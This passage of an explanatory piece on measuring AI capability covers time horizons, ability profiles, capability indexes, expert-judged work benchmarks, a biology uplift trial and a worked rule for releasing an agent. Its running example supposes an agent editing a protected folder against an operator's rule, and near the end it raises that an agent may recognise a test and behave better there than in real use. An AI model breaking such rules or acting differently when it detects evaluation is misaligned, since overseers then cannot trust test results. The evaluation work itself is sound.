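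The added tasks relieve the shortage of long ones, but METR estimated how long they would take people, so any error in those estimates would affect the horizons. Models looked much less capable on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A horizon based on tasks that a program can score would not have revealed this weakness.

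### Human time as a borrowed yardstick

Like an IQ score, a time horizon uses a scale based on human performance. But METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and it doesn't claim that agents have a human trait. A time horizon only requires that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a reason to expect agents to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together many actions than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step, and longer tasks usually have more steps. On METR's tasks, the time people needed strongly predicted whether agents succeeded.

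Nguyen and Fithian checked this relation by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and comparing it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on a logarithmic chart.

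The relation between human time and success can be much weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found little correlation between the two on questions about videos, and later work that found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Even within AI research, task length only partly predicts whether an agent will succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The differences between kinds of work were larger. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. The kinds of work may also differ in length, which could explain part of that gap, but predictions of an agent's success should still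 account for the kind of task as well as its length.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues describe each task by the abilities it requires. They wrote 18 rubrics: 11 for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two for other features that make a task harder. Each rubric defines levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example tasks for each level. A story that tests whether the reader understands another person's false belief might get a 4 for social understanding and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

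One of the two other features is *volume*. Suppose a question contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such questions, if its errors are independent. Without a rating for volume, an evaluator might conclude that the model is poor at addition. The other feature, *atypicality*, is meant to identify questions that a model may answer from memory because they resemble its training data. A separate scale rates how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions than on open ones.

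Zhou and colleagues used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which gave 289,944 ratings. They also compared the model's ratings with people's.

To measure a model on one ability, the evaluator plots its success rate against the level of that ability the questions demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly at level 2 of logical reasoning, 60% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. Its ability is then about 3.3. Some questions need little logic but a lot of chemistry, so the evaluator has to choose questions whose other demands are too low to cause most of the failures.

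Repeating this for every scale gives an *ability profile*, which the evaluator can compare with the demands of a new task. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its level on the second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. The comparison also explains the predicted failure, which an average score can't do.

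For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier that uses a question's demand levels to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. They tested 15 models and report that this classifier predicted better than classifiers that used embeddings (lists of numbers representing a question's text) and better than language models fine-tuned to make the prediction. The advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks. This makes sense if the other methods partly learned features of particular benchmarks, which wouldn't help on others.

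In the propensity study by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, demand levels were only moderately good at predicting which questions a model would get right, though success on the unanswerable questions also depended on whether the model admitted that it didn't know.

Two questions with the same ratings can also differ in difficulty for a model. GPT-4 could handle the false-belief story when the object was in a box but not when it was on the box, yet a rubric for social understanding would presumably give both versions about the same level. The atypicality rating might separate them, but only if the rater noticed that the second version was unusual. The profiles also come from models answering questions, so they would need further testing before anyone used them for agents on long jobs.

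### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An evaluator can also estimate difficulty from the models' results, without human times or rubrics. This is the usual approach in *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, is the earlier equation for ability θ and difficulty b with the slope fixed at 1, written here in log odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

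In AI evaluation, an item can be a single question or a whole benchmark. Here is an invented set of results:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 50% |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% |

Let A's ability be 0. A scored 50% on benchmark 1, so benchmark 1's difficulty is also 0. B scored 73% on benchmark 1, which corresponds to log odds of about 1, so B's ability is about 1. B scored 50% on benchmark 2, so benchmark 2's difficulty is also about 1, and C's score of 73% on it gives C an ability of about 2. The equation predicts that C would score about 88% on benchmark 1, which C never took. Real results rarely fit this neatly, so statisticians use software to find the abilities and difficulties that make the full set of results most probable.

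The research organisation Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one number per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). As in the example, the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided that results from other models link those benchmarks. Epoch AI can also add new, harder benchmarks to the scale when the best models reach 100% on the old ones.

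A point on such an index has no direct practical meaning. Adding 140 to every ability and difficulty in the example doesn't change the differences between them, so the predictions stay the same. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because multiplying all the values by five and dividing the difference by five in the equation gives the same predictions. A reader told that a model scored 150 can't tell whether it would succeed at a given job without knowing the job's difficulty on the same scale.

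The values also depend on which models and benchmarks the index includes. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics and programming, improving a model only at writing will hardly change its score.

Such an index is more useful for comparing rates of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and used the company's own benchmark index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This ratio would be the same whatever zero point and unit Anthropic had chosen. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

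A ratio of rates also assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, whereas a degree Celsius is the same change in temperature anywhere on a thermometer. In the Rasch model, one more unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. That can raise the success rate from 1% to 2.7% on a hard task or from 50% to 73% on an easier one, and users may value these two improvements very differently.

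Evaluators can give an index a practical meaning by comparing it with another measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so ten points would mean a fourfold increase. The rule is based on models that METR had tested and could fail for newer ones. It also shares the weaknesses of time horizons, which Naam thinks greatly overstate how well models can do real research work.

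Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities with a version of the Rasch model. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's time horizons. On these tasks, the human completion times served mainly to convert an ability score into hours.

### One agent on three scales

Suppose the company is considering a new agent with these invented results:

| Measure | Result |
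|---|---|
| Time horizon | 6 hours at 50%, 36 minutes at 80% |
| Ability profile | Logical reasoning 4, knowledge of programming 4, volume 2 |
| Capability index | 148, compared with 143 for the current agent |

The company wants to replace the outdated library in another project. It estimates that a contractor who had never seen the project would need three hours. That is half the 50% horizon, and the curve through the agent's two horizons gives a 60% chance of success. An employee who knows the project could do the job in 40 minutes, but using that figure would wrongly raise the expected chance of success to 79%. The company can get a probability from the horizon only if it estimates the job's length the way METR measured its tasks and the job resembles those tasks.

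Unlike the horizon or the index, the profile can suggest what might go wrong and how to avoid it. If the job demands level 3 for reasoning and programming but level 4 for volume, because it involves hundreds of files, the agent will probably fail. The company might then split the job into smaller ones, although somebody would have to combine the results.

The index suggests the new agent is generally better than the current one. By the rule of thumb, its 80% horizon is about twice as long. The company can't calculate a chance of success from a score of 148, and it would learn more by running both agents on a few of its own projects.

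None of these results shows whether the agent will leave the protected folder alone. But the company can use METR's method with a different unit. Nguyen and Fithian point out that evaluators could anchor a score to any external property of a task that predicts difficulty. For late adherence, the obvious choice is the number of messages between the rule and the request that might lead the agent to break it.

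In the earlier example, an agent followed the rule in 98% of runs when the request came at message 20 and in 80% when it came at message 400. A logistic curve through these two points falls to 95% at about message 60 and to 90% at about message 150. The company could report that the agent follows the rule at least 95% of the time for the first 60 messages and have the harness repeat the rule before message 60. With only two points, it can't check whether the curve has the right shape, so it should also test requests at messages 60 and 150 before relying on either number.

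## Checking a score against real use and decisions

The company can now say how far into a job its agent follows the opening rule, but it still has to decide whether to let the agent work overnight unattended. It should start from that decision and work out what score it needs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the head of engineering decides this for each new version of the agent. An overnight run saves $200 of an employee's time compared with a supervised one, and an edit to the protected folder costs $4,000 to find and repair. If q is the chance of such an edit in one night, the average gain in dollars is

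200 − 4,000q

This is positive only if q is below 200 / 4,000, or 5%. The score therefore has to predict the share of real overnight jobs in which the agent edits the folder, and be precise around 5%. Knowing whether an agent's rate is 0.1% or 1% wouldn't change the decision. Agent A broke the rule in 8% of runs, so it should stay under supervision, even though 92% obedience may sound good.

Another company might keep evidence for a lawsuit in the folder and estimate that an edit would cost $40,000. Its limit on the edit rate would then be 0.5%. To show that the agent stays below that limit, the company would need about 600 independent runs without an edit, by the rule of thumb that zero failures in n runs put the rate below 3/n. Making the folder read-only would be cheaper than running that test.

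A government deciding whether to restrict a model that might help people make a dangerous virus would probably accept many unnecessary restrictions to avoid wrongly allowing one dangerous model, because that mistake could do far more harm. It needs to predict what people can do with the model's help, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

### Predictive validity

To test a score's *predictive validity*, here how well it predicts edits in real jobs, evaluators should record their predictions before collecting outcomes on tasks and models that nobody used to build the evaluation. If they chose the tasks and weights by looking at six agents, a good fit to those six is weak evidence, because they could have kept adjusting until the score fitted. They should also check whether a predictor that is easier to obtain, such as an agent's release date, predicts success just as well, since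 the company then wouldn't need the test.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a check on unseen models. Human judges normally score the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, by deciding whether a client would accept the work. The developers built an automated judge and set its threshold so that it accepted about as much work from four older systems as people did, around 3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

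| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order). It would be good enough to choose the better of two models. But a firm relying on its scores and planning to use any model with an acceptance rate above 10% would have made the wrong decision about both.

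Correlations between tests can't replace a check against real use. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models on question-answering benchmarks, dialogue games such as Taboo, and tests of particular cognitive abilities. Scores for working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly with success in the games but not with the benchmarks. This is a reason to include interactive tasks in an evaluation. But eight models are a small sample, and success in a game is still a test result, not a measure of real use. Several mathematics benchmarks could correlate perfectly with one another and still not predict whether a model helps an engineer.

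Few benchmarks closely resemble real use. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles included a comparison of results with a more realistic setting. At least 27% relied partly on whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, a math exam that doesn't allow calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

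The review credited about half of the articles with evidence of construct validity, including some whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain. When two of them coded the same 46 articles, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. The review covers six academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own.

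Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Their checklist asks authors to justify the benchmark's relevance with real-world applications. An author could do that with a good argument, without following a deployed system, so a company relying on the benchmark would still have to collect data on outcomes itself.

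### Matching capability profiles to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to predict which work suits an AI system before anyone deploys it. They measure the system's capabilities, ask employees which capabilities their work needs, and combine the results.

For the first part, the researchers collected 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question requires each of 18 capabilities, from 0 to 5, using the rubric method of Zhou and colleagues. The models' ratings didn't agree for attention or for remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both capabilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that required one capability often required others too. A statistical model then estimated each system's capabilities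 from the questions it got right and wrong, giving extra weight to the capability in which the system was furthest below the level a question required.

For the second part, 410 employees in six kinds of job each chose the five most important of 18 work activities. For each activity, they picked five capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The suitability S of a system for an activity is

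log S = Σ w_k · c_k

where c_k is the system's estimated level on capability k, on a logarithmic scale, and w_k is the share of points that employees gave to that capability.

The researchers profiled three Google and three OpenAI models. All six had similar strengths and weaknesses, with the highest average score in factual knowledge (5.59) and the lowest in keeping track of objects (0.29). Gemini 3.1 Pro suited all 18 activities best, and Gemini 3 Flash came second in each. A company choosing among these six would have picked the same model for every activity, so the separate profiles didn't help with that choice. The profiles could still help decide which activities to automate first. In one company with 35 respondents, communicating and researching looked most promising to automate.

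Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known capabilities. The estimates recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. But the simulated answers came from the same equations the method uses to interpret them. The researchers acknowledge that the test therefore doesn't show that real systems follow those equations, and they haven't compared suitability scores with results at work.

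The formula also measures how important a capability is to a job, which can differ from how much of it the job demands. Suppose an activity gives weights of 0.5 to knowledge, 0.3 to language and 0.2 to tracking objects. A system with levels of 5.6, 4.0 and 0.3 gets

0.5 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 4.06

A system with a level of 4.0 on all three gets 4.0, so the formula ranks it below the system that can barely track objects, even if losing track of one object ruins the job. Prunty and colleagues call their scores comparative and recommend them for choosing what to pilot. A company could also use a pilot to test the scores, by trying activities with high, middling and low suitability. It could then check whether the success rates follow the same order and whether a plain average of benchmark scores would have predicted them equally well.

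### Paid and expert-judged work

Evaluators can tie a test more closely to real outcomes by using real work as the task. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report a top score of 74% as of February 2026, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro.

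*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The projects include product animations, floor plans and music arrangements, and took people 28.9 hours on average. Judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at launch. The latest figures from the Center for AI Safety are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the jump to July 2026 and gives 16.1% for the top score. The two top scores differ by much less than the standard error, which is about 2.4 points with 240 projects.

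GPT-5.2 had a win-or-tie rate of 71% on GDPval and succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Neither figure is the share of work the model can do. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, while Remote Labor Index projects mostly require pictures, video and 3D models, which language models handle less well. The GDPval result is therefore more relevant to an accounting firm, and the Remote Labor Index result is more relevant to an animation studio.

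Some of the rise since launch may also come from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project, while newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50. A studio that gives its agent less time and money should expect a lower success rate.

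GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and judges on the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time. The higher figure doesn't necessarily show that the judges were more reliable, because two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them. Agreement on the accepted projects would be better evidence of reliability.

Judging this work takes some effort, because a judge who looks at only part of it can miss flaws in the rest. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

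The Remote Labor Index also shows a limit of time horizons. The models' success rate on its projects didn't fall as the projects took people longer, so knowing that a project takes a freelancer 20 hours doesn't help predict whether an agent can do it.

Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but don't think a high score would mean AI can replace whole jobs. Both benchmarks give the agent all the information it needs and let it submit its work only once, whereas employees often have to find out what a client wants and revise the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context. In APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham review, agents have to find the relevant files for banking, consulting and legal tasks among irrelevant ones, and the top score was 30%.

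Workers' judgements can also cover many more tasks in less depth. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on a few.

All these judges imagine a client or an employer. Researchers could check their verdicts by delivering AI work on new projects to clients who have agreed to take part, and recording how often the clients accept it, ask for changes or pay someone else to redo it.

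### People working with a model

Language models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, raising concern that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured a real outcome directly. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a language model.

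Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Far fewer people succeeded, but the predicted ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval, so the trial doesn't rule out the relative benefit they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

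Partial progress was more informative. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

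Participants used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available in the last weeks, so the result isn't an estimate for the models of late 2026. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for help. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. The study is good evidence that a high score on written questions can overstate how much a model helps a beginner at the bench. A government more worried about missing a real danger than about a false alarm shouldn't treat the study as proof of safety, because the interval includes a large benefit.

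Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who didn't, which is close to what a recent article in *Science*, "The next Turing tests", recommends. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, the article recommends that evaluators stop asking whether AI can match or replace a person, and proposes three standpoints instead. The first is *diversity*, where evaluators ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. Prunty and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the article, also try to measure this. The second is *partnership*, where evaluators ask whether working with AI makes people more capable or leaves them dependent and less skilled. The third is *systemicity*, where they ask whether the use of AI benefits society as a whole.

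These standpoints add outcomes that a score might have to predict. If the company's programmers stop reading the code their agent changes, they may become worse at repairing it, and a count of edited folders would not show this. The company could check by timing their repairs without the agent once a year. Outcomes for society are much harder to connect to a test of one system, because they also depend on how many people use it and how institutions respond.

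### Developers' measures of their own research

Anthropic has two measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first, its R&D Automation Index, estimates the share of the company's R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The second is whether the pace of progress has doubled and stayed at that level.

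Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the index. If newer models give Claude more credit than older ones did, the index can rise without any change in the work. Outside experts could rate a random sample of the same projects without knowing the models' ratings or the month, and Anthropic could publish how closely the experts' ratings match the models'. Using the same rater for the February and August samples would remove the effect of changing raters.

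Even an accurate 26% wouldn't establish how much faster the research is going. Suppose Claude now instantly completes tasks that used to take 26% of the working time, and everything else takes as long as before. The research would then go 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to eliminate half of the working time. The real effect could be larger, since Claude may also speed up the work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check what Claude does. To find out, Anthropic could randomly assign comparable projects to teams with and without the newest model and compare how long they take to get results of equal quality.

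Applying the twofold criterion requires evidence about the pace of progress itself. METR's estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic's benchmark index doesn't show whether the criterion is met, because its interval includes values above and below two. Progress can also speed up because a company buys more computers or hires more people. A developer that has to act at a threshold should decide in advance what it will do if the interval includes the threshold. If missing a real acceleration would be the worse mistake, the developer could act as soon as the upper end of the interval passes two.

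### A release rule for the folder

The company in the folder example has similar uncertainty around its 5% limit. Suppose half of all new versions of the agent would edit the folder in 2% of overnight jobs and half in 8%, and the company would use each version for 100 nights. The company gains $200 − $80 = $120 a night from a 2% version and loses $320 − $200 = $120 a night from an 8% version. Blocking a good version (a false alarm) therefore costs $12,000, and so does releasing a bad one.

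The company tests each version on its 50 tasks with six runs each. The standard error is about 2.3 points for an 8% version and, if it shrinks as it would for a simple proportion, 1.2 points for a 2% version. A normal approximation, which is rough for rates this low, gives these results for three possible rules:

| Release if the measured edit rate is at most | Bad versions released | Good versions blocked | Average cost of mistakes per version |
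|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 20% | $1,300 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | $530 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.6% | $610 |

The company sets the limit at 4%, a little below the break-even point, because scores for bad versions vary more, so a bad version can look acceptable by luck. It also requires the agent to finish most of the jobs, because the $200 saving depends on finished work.

Before release, the company writes down its prediction. A version that scored 2% in the test should edit the folder on about two of the next 100 nights. The company then logs file changes on its real projects, as it did in the test. Suppose the log shows edits on seven of those nights. If the true rate were 2%, seven or more would happen less than 1% of the time, so the test probably underestimated the rate. At 7%, the agent loses the company $80 a night, so the company puts the agent back under supervision while looking for the reason.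 The reason may be that real jobs run longer than the test tasks, or that the agent recognised the test.

These records only cover versions that passed. If the company never runs a blocked version, it can't discover that the rule blocked a good one. It could run some blocked versions each night on a copy of that night's job, where an edit does no harm, and compare their edit rates with their test scores.

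The company can add the seven jobs to its test, which should make the test more realistic. It then has to check the revised test against new nights, because the seven jobs are now part of the test.
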